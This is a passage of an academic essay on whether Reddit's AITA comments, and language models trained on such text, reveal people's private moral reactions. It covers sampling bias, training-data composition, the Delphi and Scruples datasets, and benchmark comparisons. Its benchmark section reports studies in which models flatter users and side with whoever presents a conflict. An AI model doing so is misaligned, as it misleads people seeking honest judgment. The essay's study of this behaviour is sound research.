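A researcher can learn almost nothing from one comment. An estimate from 10,000 comments is very precise but wrong, with the true value far outside its likely range. Brady and colleagues' finding suggests that a systematic error of this kind affects judgments of outrage in political tweets, and collecting more tweets would not reduce it.

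A constant bias cancels when the question is about change. If the critics' anger rises from 3 to 4, the software's average rises from 5 to 6, and the researcher correctly sees an increase of one point. A constant bias also doesn't change a correlation, as in the earlier comparison between AITA's verdicts and those of paid participants. Pellert and colleagues' result therefore supports using text to find out whether people are in a worse mood than last week, but not how bad their mood is.

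Comparisons between groups are reliable only if readers' bias is the same for each group. Suppose Ruth's critics and defenders feel equally strongly, at 3, but readers overrate condemnation by two points and rate sympathy accurately. Even with ten thousand comments of each kind, the averages will be close to 5 and 3, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the critics care more. This could happen in practice, because observers in Brady and colleagues' data overestimated outrage more than happiness.

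A large sample can make a relationship statistically significant even when it runs in the wrong direction. Kross and colleagues simulated how their word-count results would change as the number of observations grew. Significant links between words and feelings appeared, but in three of the six models the link ran opposite to what theory predicts. A researcher who looked only at significance would have concluded that the method worked.

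### Whether the reasons people give explain their reactions

Comments contain reasons as well as feelings. "He could have hired movers" seems to explain why the commenter thinks Ruth did nothing wrong. In an influential 2001 article, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that such reasons mostly come after the reaction. On his view, people quickly and automatically sense that an act is right or wrong, then look for supporting arguments when they need to persuade someone. They reason like a lawyer defending a client, but feel as if they are seeking the truth like a judge. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment, but thought this was rare. He thought reasons played a larger role between people, because one person's argument can trigger a new reaction in another.

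Part of Jonathan Haidt's evidence came from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy conducted with 30 students. In the best-known story they used, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many gave up one reason after another and admitted they could not explain their verdict, but still kept it. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

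If the students' reasons had produced their judgments, the judgments should have weakened when the students lost those reasons. Haidt concluded that something else had produced the judgments. If he is right, "He could have hired movers" would be good evidence for an AITA researcher that the commenter sides with Ruth and expects other users to accept this argument, but weak evidence of what made the commenter side with her.

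Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this interpretation in 2015. They asked people whether they believed the story's assurances, and many did not. Someone who still thinks that sex is likely to hurt the siblings has a reason to condemn it, even after the interviewer has declared that reason refuted. Others held that incest violates a moral norm even if it harms nobody, which is also a reason. After accounting for both groups, the researchers found that very few people condemned the act without a reason.

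Cillian McHugh and colleagues later defended a weaker version of the original finding. They reported that many people who endorse a principle when a researcher offers it don't mention it unprompted or don't apply it consistently to other cases. Agreeing with a reason does not show that it influenced the person's judgment.

Royzman and colleagues' point applies directly to forums, where readers often doubt the story. Suppose Ruth writes that Tom "was totally fine with it", and a commenter condemns her for hurting him. The commenter may not believe that Tom was fine. Anyone who takes the post at face value will think the commenter's reason is false, and may attribute the verdict to an unexplained feeling. A researcher should ask what the commenter thinks happened before treating the justification as an afterthought.

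The dispute also does not address most AITA conflicts. Haidt and his colleagues removed the usual reasons for disapproval from their story, while Ruth's story contains many, including a promise, a late text and a friend left with the boxes. People who struggle to explain their disgust at incest may know why they are annoyed with Ruth. But when many good reasons are available, people can easily pick one afterwards, so a fluent explanation does not prove that the reason came before the annoyance.

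How much this matters depends on the theory. Prinz's version of sentimentalism requires the disposition to feel anger, and is compatible with the stated reason being an afterthought. Wiggins and McDowell need to know whether the reaction is merited, and a reason can help to show that even if it played no part in causing the reaction. The problem is most serious for a researcher who wants to know which features of Ruth's conduct people react to, because a tally of stated reasons shows this only if the reasons are accurate reports.

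An experiment can test a reason without relying on anyone's account of their own mind. Each new reader would read a randomly chosen version of Ruth's story, either one where Tom could easily have paid for movers or one where he couldn't afford them. If readers blame Ruth much more when Tom couldn't afford movers, then whether he could afford them affects their reaction, as the comment implies. If they blame her equally in both versions, but those who clear her keep mentioning movers whenever the story allows it, the remark is more likely a justification they found afterwards.

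## Judging what a language model has learned from the text

Developers may include forum threads, and the judgments in them, in a language model's pretraining text. Researchers may turn threads into a labelled dataset and train a model to reproduce the labels, or they may use the forum's verdicts as a benchmark, a fixed test on which a model scores well by agreeing with the forum.

Suppose the comments in a thread blame Ruth more than its readers do. Pretraining on the thread makes a model more likely to predict comments that blame her. If the thread is in a labelled dataset, blaming her counts as the right answer, and if it is in a benchmark, a model that matched the readers would lose marks.

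### What next-token prediction learns

Pretraining pulls a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. Let *c* be the text so far, *q*(*x* | *c*) the probability the model gives to the next token *x*, and *p*(*x* | *c*) how often *x* actually follows. The average penalty splits into two parts:

average penalty = −Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) log *q*(*x* | *c*) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It reaches its minimum of zero only when they match.

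Ruth's thread had 24 comments labelled YTA and 12 labelled NTA, although only 40 per cent of its readers blamed her. If we treat each label as one token, a model that gives YTA a probability of 67 per cent has an average penalty of 0.64. A model that gives it 40 per cent, the readers' figure, has a penalty of 0.78. Training on many threads like this one would therefore push a model away from the readers' view and toward the commenters'.

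The model also predicts comments from Ruth's account of the move, not from the move itself, and Tom's account might lead to different comments. If the developer keeps threads together, the context includes earlier comments too. The most likely fourth comment after three furious ones may differ from the most likely first comment, so the model need not learn any single verdict on Ruth.

Real models do not reach the optimum. They may not have been trained on Ruth's story, in which case they have to generalise from similar ones. This makes their predictions less exact but does not remove the bias, because the readers who said nothing are also missing from the similar threads.

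### Reddit in the training data

Outsiders know little about how much Reddit text the leading models learned from, because developers seldom publish the makeup of their training data. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) write that language models train extensively on Reddit, including AITA, but they don't say what share of the training data it makes up.

Older models give some idea of what language models are trained on. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced which text was included, though most of it came from other sites. An enlarged version of the collection made up 22 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3 in 2020. Google reported that half the training text for its 2022 model PaLM came from social media conversations, but did not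 name the sites.

The clearest public record is Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens that Soldaini and colleagues described in 2024. Reddit supplied about 3 per cent of it. The team dropped comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes, which would have excluded a typical two-line verdict. They also stored each post and comment as a separate document, because this worked better in their tests than keeping threads together. A model trained on this part of Dolma could learn how people phrase blame, but it would not be trained on Ruth's story and the replies together. So even an exact figure for Reddit's share would not show how much a model had learned about the forum's verdicts.

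Reddit sells access to its text. Its 2024 stock-market filing disclosed licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year, and OpenAI announced an agreement that May. In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, and later the search company Perplexity, accusing them of taking its content without permission. The contracts and lawsuits show that AI companies value the text, but they don't show how much of it any particular model learned from.

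### From forum verdicts to crowdworkers' labels

Labelled datasets are easier to inspect. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 AITA stories from November 2018 to April 2019 and 626,714 verdicts from top-level comments. They kept the count for each label as well as the winning verdict, and trained models to predict how the verdicts would split.

Lourie and colleagues treat each label's share as an estimate of the probability that a member of the community holds that opinion. The share more directly estimates the probability that a commenter who gives a verdict will write that label. In Ruth's thread, the probability that a member blames her is 40 per cent, while the probability that a commenter who gives a verdict will write that she is to blame is 67 per cent.

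Many of the shares are also imprecise, because half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer. In one example, all seven commenters sided with someone who had shut the door on a salesman. If only 70 per cent of potential commenters took that person's side, all seven in a sample would still do so about 8 per cent of the time.

Lourie and colleagues also had their models output a distribution over possible splits between the labels, because a single probability can be ambiguous. A model that gives YTA a probability of 0.5 may be predicting an even split, or it may be predicting near-unanimity without indicating which side will win. With two labels, distributions with parameters of 50 and 50 or of 0.5 and 0.5 both average 0.5, but the first describes a confident prediction of an even split and the second describes a lopsided thread that could go either way. This helps researchers find stories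 that divide commenters, but it can't show whether silent readers disagree with them.

*Scruples* also contains 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the stories. For these pairs, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the less ethical action. All five workers who judged one pair thought it was worse to ask a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

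Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments of short descriptions, relied much more heavily on crowdworkers. It first appeared in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), and a public demonstration later received more than four million queries. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It judged that killing a bear was acceptable to save a child but not to please a child.

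The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes a training collection of 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It names four sources:

| Source | Judgments | What crowdworkers did | Link to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Wrote rules of thumb and judged actions | Draws heavily on AITA |
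| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote short stories with a moral and an immoral action | Builds on Social Chemistry |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Judged whether social media posts were offensive | Includes Reddit posts |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Labelled clear-cut scenarios | Includes some Reddit text |

Delphi therefore learned from crowdworkers' judgments rather than AITA's verdicts. The forum supplied many of the situations, so the data may still favor conflicts that people think are worth posting about. Commenters' reasons for speaking up or staying silent do not affect the labels, but the crowdworkers' own biases do. Many of the crowdworkers were also writing general rules, which, on Smith's account, are weaker evidence of a reaction than a response to a particular act.

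Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the score cannot reveal a bias both sets share. If the workers were too harsh on people who cancel plans, Delphi would score well by being equally harsh. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined Delphi's principles and found that they tended to mirror those of the demographic groups that supplied the labels.

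### Averaging judgments into a norm

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to deriving a moral verdict from collected judgments. They recall Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that morality has no such independently measurable answer, so treating the average judgment as correct is a category error.

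Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgments from those places could learn the prejudice. They add that societies have abandoned views such as the defence of slavery because people dissented from the majority, and that people cannot debate with an average of judgments.

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of people's moral judgments, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply to this in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), a later version of their critique. They argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" about a new case issues a moral verdict, whatever its makers intend. They also point out that a good description of people's views should contain contradictions, but a usable norm should not.

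A model can avoid the contradiction by reporting how people's judgments are split, as *Scruples* does, but then its output no longer settles what to do. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* asks how a machine should act when 70 per cent of annotators think an action is right and 30 per cent think it is wrong.

In their 2025 paper on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism, writing that a model built only from crowdsourced judgments will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed using principles of justice to correct common judgments while also refining the principles in light of those judgments. Delphi supplies only the judgments, though the researchers also test ways of adding principles.

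A sentimentalist can only partly answer Talat and colleagues. On Prinz's view, there is something to measure, namely what a given community is disposed to resent, and a fair sample of that community would help. An average across several communities would not help, since it might describe none of them. On Wiggins's and McDowell's views, the objection stands, because a response that most people have may still be unmerited.

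### When the forum supplies the right answers

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 AITA posts and compared their verdicts with the one in each thread's top comment. The models included GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, and newer systems have since replaced all seven.

A model can be about as lenient as the forum overall and still disagree with it on many individual posts. GPT-4 came closest to the forum's overall rate, answering NTA on 75 per cent of posts, compared with the forum's 76.4 per cent. But the two often cleared different people, so their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

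If the top comment misrepresents readers, some of GPT-4's apparent errors may match readers' views better than the forum's verdict does. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the models with all the commenters who gave a verdict. When more of the seven models condemned a poster, a larger share of commenters did too. This pattern would hold even if the threads had a constant bias, so it is better evidence of which conduct people judge more severely than of how many people condemn it.

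Russo and colleagues used the full split of verdicts. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, but worried that models might have memorised AITA or recognise its style. They had a model rewrite each post without the forum's language, then asked it three times whether the result came from AITA. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of posts that it never recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. These dilemmas may not be typical of the forum.

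For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many verdicts as commenters had given, then compared the share of each group's verdicts that found the conduct acceptable. The best single models differed from commenters by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was smaller where commenters agreed and rose to about 34 points where they were evenly divided.

Part of that gap is chance. There were about 32 human judgments per dilemma, and two samples of that size would differ by about 10 points on average even if commenters and a model each had an even chance of giving either verdict. The rest is too large to be chance, but it isn't necessarily the model's error. In the invented case of Ruth, commenters differ from readers by 27 points, so a model that matched the readers perfectly would do worse on this benchmark than the best models did.

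The benchmark also does not test whether models can predict how divided people are. A model might be able to estimate that readers are split and still give the same verdict every time. Having it predict the share of readers who blame Ruth would be more useful to a researcher studying reactions.

Russo and colleagues also found that models drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons than commenters did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for the commenters' ten most common. Prompting models with values that commenters tend to raise on each topic brought the models' reasons closer to the commenters'. But if commenters choose some of their reasons to please an audience, models prompted this way will reproduce those choices too.

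*ELEPHANT* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used AITA posts to measure flattery by language models. It took posts whose writers the forum had found at fault and counted how often a model said they were not. This treats the forum's verdicts as correct. For example, a model might clear 50 of 100 posters whom the forum had condemned, while private readers would clear only 20. By the readers' standard, the other 80 are at fault, and the model wrongly cleared between 30 and 50 of them, depending on how many of the readers' 20 it also cleared. Its rate of flattery would then be between 38 and 63 per cent.

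The same team also presented conflicts from both sides. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that the models sided with whoever was asking in nearly half the cases. This test depends less on the forum being right, because it compares a model's answers with each other. It should still let the model answer that nobody is at fault, since telling both Ruth and Tom that they had done nothing wrong would not be contradictory.

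Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models without treating the forum's verdicts as the right answers. They reworded 2,939 posts from early 2025 and checked whether each model's verdict changed. Repeating the same prompt changed about 8 per cent of verdicts, and so did trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Rewriting a post in the first person without the forum's language changed 21.3 per cent, and rewriting it in the third person changed 27.3 per cent.

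Two people checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. A skew in the forum's verdicts could not have produced these results, because the researchers compared each model with itself. The results limit what we can conclude from a single prompt. If rewording Ruth's story reverses the model's verdict, the first verdict is weak evidence of how anyone would react to what she did.

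### Whether a model can tell performance from reaction

A pretrained model has learned from diaries, novels, interviews and published surveys as well as AITA, the only source considered so far in the case against using models as evidence. Some of these other texts contrast what people say with what they think, as when a guest in a novel praises the dinner aloud but privately hates it.

Jacob Andreas develops the idea behind this reply in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argues that a model predicting the next word can infer what kind of person is likely to have produced the text so far, including that person's beliefs and goals, and use this to predict what comes next. The argument does not require the model to have beliefs or goals of its own. In symbols:

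*p*(comment | context) = Σ *p*(writer | context) × *p*(comment | writer, context)

Here "writer" means a kind of person in a kind of situation, such as a forum regular seeking votes or someone writing in a diary. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the total on the left. But a model that can estimate the parts on the right will predict varied text better, so it may learn to estimate them during training. A researcher could then prompt it for the diarist's view of Ruth instead of the forum regular's.

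Models infer a good deal about writers. One of Andreas's examples is a 2017 OpenAI model trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It developed a single internal unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, and researchers changed the tone of the reviews it generated by setting that unit's value. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models comments by real Reddit users. The best model inferred facts such as the writer's location, income and sex with up to 85 per cent accuracy.

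Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewording results fit this account, since a model that associates AITA with particular customs should respond differently when a post no longer uses the forum's language. But they do not show that rewording brought the models closer to private opinion. Russo and colleagues did not get better results by telling models to answer as AITA members of a certain age and gender. That is evidence against relying on simple demographic prompts, though a writer's age and gender may have little to do with whether they are performing.

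It is harder to infer a private reaction than a writer's location, because the same comments can come from very different readers. Here are two ways to produce Ruth's thread:

| | Readers who blame Ruth | Readers who do not | Comments blaming her | Comments clearing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics comment more often | 400, of whom 6% comment | 600, of whom 2% comment | 24 | 12 |
| Both sides comment equally often | 667, of whom 3.6% comment | 333, of whom 3.6% comment | 24 | 12 |

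No model, however capable, could distinguish these cases using only the thread. It would also need evidence about who comments and who keeps quiet. Some of that evidence may be in its training data, for instance in surveys of forum users or in posts by people who admit to typing one thing while thinking another. Diaries only partly solve the problem, because most readers of Ruth's story will not write about her there either.

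The reply therefore shows only that a model could separate performance from reaction. To test whether a model does, researchers could collect private verdicts on new stories, have a random half of the participants also comment in public, and keep all the answers out of models' training data. They would then have the model predict how verdicts on each story split in private and in public.

The stories should include some where public comments are harsher than private opinion and some where they are kinder. Otherwise, a model could succeed by always predicting that people are milder in private. If public blame were 67 per cent for one story and 25 per cent for another, and private blame were 40 and 45 per cent, the model would have to predict a fall of 27 points for the first and a rise of 20 for the second. The model should also do better than a simple rule based on the topic and the size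 of the thread.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings could also look for a part of its computation that tracks whether a writer has an audience, alter it, and see whether the predicted verdicts move toward the verdicts people give in private. If they did so on new stories, the model would be using the distinction between public and private verdicts as well as representing it.

### How later training changes the verdict

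A company does not usually release a model straight after pretraining. It trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. One common method rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. Its optimum has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

The constant *β* sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the pretrained model gives YTA a probability of two thirds after Ruth's story, and raters' liking for reassurance triples the weight of NTA. The weights become two thirds for YTA and one for NTA, so the probability of YTA falls to 40 per cent. That equals the share of readers who blame Ruth, but only by coincidence, because nobody in the process measured what readers thought. With a different reward, the model might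 have given YTA a probability of 20 or 80 per cent.

Models from different companies disagree widely about the same posts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), three models judged the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters in a larger collection. Before seeing each other's answers, GPT-4.1 gave NTA on 79 to 85 per cent of posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on about 55 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 51 per cent. These answers cannot all match the forum's opinion. The range was even wider in the earlier seven-model study, where Llama 2 answered YTA on 79.2 per cent of posts and Claude Haiku on 8.3 per cent.

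These comparisons do not isolate the effect of later training, because the models also differ in size and pretraining data. A researcher could test this effect more cleanly by giving the same stories to one model before and after its later training, and some developers release both versions. The researcher should format each story as a forum thread for the pretrained version, because it continues text and may not follow instructions.

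How often a model blames the narrator also depends on what it is asked to do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models 1,200 original and altered posts, chosen to include a balance of verdicts, with and without instructions to assign blame. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when told to give a verdict and then explain it, but in 9.2 per cent when given only the story. Many answers to the story alone offered support or practical advice instead.

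Another model sorted those free-form answers into verdicts, and two human judges doing the same task agreed only 66 per cent of the time. They agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole fall. If Ruth pastes her story into a chatbot and receives sympathy, she learns how that model responds to a story without a question, but very little about how many people would blame her.

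## Testing the text against measured reactions and correcting it

Measured reactions are those that researchers record by some method other than reading the online text. A researcher who suspects that AITA overstates how much people blame Ruth needs these measurements, because more AITA comments would repeat the suspected error.

### Choosing what to compare the text with

Every measure of people's reactions has some error. Thousands of people can judge a story from the forum in a private survey, so any difference between their verdicts and the forum's can't be due to differences between stories. But respondents only read about Ruth, and Jordan and Rand's experiments suggest that some may answer as if they had an audience. Prompts during daily life reach people soon after a real event, but each participant reports a different event. Bodily signs such as sweating palms are hard to fake, but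 they show only that someone is aroused, not whom they blame. Behaviour is more convincing than words because it often requires effort or sacrifice, but the motive can be unclear, since Tom may refuse to help Ruth next time because he is angry or because he has a bad back.

| Measure | Main strength | Main weakness | Theory it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private survey | Many people judge the same case | People may answer as if watched or mispredict themselves | Hume, Smith |
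| Prompts in daily life | Real events, still fresh | Everyone reports a different event | Prinz |
| Bodily measures | Hard to fake | Show arousal better than its cause | Prinz, alongside reports of feeling |
| Observed behaviour | Has real consequences | One act can have many motives | Gibbard, on norms that grip people |

Researchers should check the text against a measure that doesn't share the error they want to detect. To find out whether comments exaggerate their writers' anger, they can privately ask the writers how angry they were, as Brady and colleagues did with political tweets. Asking only writers would not show whether commenters represent readers, so for that question researchers have to reach people who read the story and didn't comment.

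### Imagined reactions and real ones

A commenter who writes "I'd be furious" was not the one left with the boxes and is predicting their own reaction, which people often do poorly.

In an experiment published in 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues had some participants witness a white person's racist act toward a black person, while others read about it or watched it on video. According to York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*, people expected to be very upset and to take action, but many of those who were there responded with indifference. A later review, *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019), found that people often overestimate how strongly acts of prejudice will affect them.

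The witnesses' reactions may not be truer than the imagined ones. According to the Yale Daily News, the psychologists Smith and Mackie suggested that people who imagined the scene thought of themselves as egalitarians, while the witnesses thought of themselves as cooperative research participants with a task to finish. If so, the same witness could have reacted strongly at a bus stop, because real reactions depend on the setting and a laboratory is an unusual one.

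The wording of a survey question about Ruth therefore matters. Readers asked "How angry would you be in Tom's place?" have to predict their anger, and their answers may be too high for the same reason that "I'd be furious" is. "How angry are you with Ruth?" is a better question for finding out how strangers react to the story, because it is about a feeling they have now. To find out how Ruth's friends would react, researchers should ask her friends.

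Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared an imagined decision with a real one. Each of 192 students entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34 per cent of them said they would not press the button, whereas 16 per cent of the students in the room did not press it.

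All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one individual to save several. Their ratings predicted what the second group said they would do, but not what the first group did. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculated that the study had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. The ratings did predict how much the first group doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. This suggests that such ratings are more useful for testing a standard that refers to feelings than for predicting conduct.

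The victims were mice. The students were on average 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, though excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. The study also compared the students' general outlook, measured on other dilemmas, with a single act. Asking the students while they were in the room which choice they thought was morally right would have shown whether they acted against their own judgment of that case.

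### How outsiders judged the forum's dilemmas

The experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a more direct test of AITA, because people from outside the forum judged its stories. The 135 posts had drawn 54,827 verdicts on the forum, with at least 50 for each post. The 2,159 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research.

Each participant gave a verdict and a confidence rating twice on each of two dilemmas. Between the two answers, one randomly chosen group saw how the forum had split, one saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, and one saw both. A control group instead chose a topic label for the story.

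| What participants saw | Changed verdict | Weakened (changed verdict or lost confidence) | Strengthened, among those whose confidence could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 3.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 6.6% | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| The forum's split | 8.9% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw only the split, 27.3 per cent of judgments weakened when the participant was in the forum's minority, compared with 7.9 per cent when they were in the majority. One participant in the group that saw both kinds of information said "the power of the crowd" had removed a small remaining doubt. The study measured only immediate changes, so some may have worn off by the next day.

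Chen and colleagues did not report how closely outsiders' first verdicts matched the forum's, so the comparison here is our own calculation from their tables. In the two groups that later saw the forum's split, participants initially sided with its majority in 1,241 of 2,156 judgments, or 58 per cent. On the forum, an average of 66 per cent of the verdicts on each dilemma agreed with the majority.

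The participants agreed with the majority about 58 per cent of the time. If they had judged the way commenters did, they would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time. They leaned the same way as commenters overall, but only half as far from an even split.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the 2,156 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about two points, but it is somewhat wider because many people judged the same stories. Chance also slightly inflates the forum's figure, because one side will come out ahead by luck even on an evenly divided post. Half the posts had more than 200 verdicts, so this probably adds no more than about a point.

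Carelessness is not a good explanation either. Random answers would pull the figure toward 50 per cent, but half of all answers would have to be random to lower it from 66 to 58, and 98 per cent of participants passed all three attention checks.

Uneven commenting could produce the gap if, in a thread with these average figures, people on the majority side commented about 1.4 times as readily as people on the other side. Conformity could contribute too, because commenters can read the thread before they write. Seeing the split led participants to change 8.9 per cent of their verdicts. If every change had been toward the majority, the majority would have gained about nine points, roughly the size of the gap. Some people surely moved the other way, so a single look at a tally probably explains only part of the gap.

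The average also doesn't show how outsiders judged individual dilemmas. They might have sided with the majority 58 per cent of the time on every dilemma, in which case the forum would merely exaggerate agreement. Or they might have matched the forum's 66 per cent on three quarters of the dilemmas and reversed it on the rest (0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 34 = 58), in which case the forum would give the wrong verdict on a quarter of them. A researcher could check this with Chen and colleagues' published data by comparing the forum's verdicts on each dilemma with about 32 first verdicts from outsiders, all given before they saw anything about other people's views.

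The 58 and 66 per cent apply only to these 135 dilemmas, not to AITA as a whole. The team oversampled divided posts, and in 105 of the 135 the minority held between 30 and 50 per cent of the verdicts. The gap might be larger or smaller on the one-sided threads that are more common on the forum. The posts date from April 2020 or earlier, and the participants answered at least five years later, so some of the difference may reflect changing opinions. The participants were online volunteers fluent in English, and 39 per cent lived in the United States, 24 per cent in South Africa and 12 per cent in the United Kingdom, a different mix from the forum's. Yudkin and colleagues' census-matched sample does not solve this problem, because its members described their own dilemmas instead of judging the forum's.

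### Testing text-trained models against surveys

Researchers have more often tested language models than the forum text itself. If a model trained on online writing can reproduce survey answers, it may have learned something about private judgments despite the faults of its training data.

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of the scenarios, making small changes in wording that changed the meaning. Models' ratings correlated strongly with people's on the original scenarios but considerably less on the rewritten ones. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar wording.

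Another objection is that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 situations. Ratings by two OpenAI models correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also used only a small part of the rating scale.

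Five invented ratings show how this can happen. Suppose people and two models rate these acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral):

| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends Saturday helping a friend move | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Lends the friend some boxes | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Recommends a removal company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives two hours late to help | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
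| Cancels that morning to go to a concert | −2 | −4 | −1.5 |
| **Correlation with people** | | **1.00** | **0.95** |
| **Average error** | | **1.2** | **0.4** |

Model A doubles every rating people give. Its correlation with their ratings is perfect, because doubling, like a constant bias, leaves a correlation unchanged. But it puts Ruth's conduct at the bottom of the scale. Model B is much closer to people's ratings, but it does not distinguish arriving late from cancelling. Its correlation is still 0.95 because it separates the good acts from the bad ones. A high correlation across obviously different acts is therefore weak evidence that a model can rank the similar quarrels on a forum.

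The averages also don't show how people differ. If five people rate Ruth's cancellation −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, the average is −2. A model that answers −2 every time matches that average but reproduces none of the disagreement.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) responded to these criticisms with a new test. It collected ratings of 144 scenarios from a sample of 727 people matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Half the scenarios were newly written, so the models were unlikely to have met them in training. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5, and slightly less on the new scenarios alone.

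GPT-5 had the highest correlation but not the smallest errors. Its typical error (root mean square) was 1.0 points on the scale from −4 to 4, compared with about 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B, a smaller Chinese model. The averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by about 0.23 points. GPT-5's ratings were not consistently too high or too low, so its errors partly cancelled across scenarios. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

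Dillion and colleagues first tried to estimate the spread of people's answers by asking each model the same question 500 times and treating the answers as if they came from 500 people. This worked poorly. The models did better when asked directly for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings or, in GPT-5's case, for the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. These results support asking a model directly what share of readers would blame Ruth.

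The team also replied to the rewording study, noting that some of the rewritten scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", so people's ratings of them may mean little. Models matched people's ratings better on scenarios that people found clear. That weakens the earlier criticism but doesn't remove it, because AITA posts are often confusing.

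Models did much worse on survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. Across countries and questions, GPT-4.1's predicted averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the real ones. Another model, Llama 3.3, received the age, sex, education and other details of individual respondents, but its predictions of their answers had a correlation of only 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a separate study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others. A model that predicts American averages well may therefore be a poor guide to the reactions of a particular commenter or of readers in other countries.

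A model can also match people's verdicts for the wrong reasons. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that three models' moral ratings of sentences correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. But the models' ratings of the same sentences' grammar also correlated with people's moral ratings, at about 0.4. Someone who asks a model to rate how angry a comment sounds should check whether the rating partly reflects how badly Ruth behaved.

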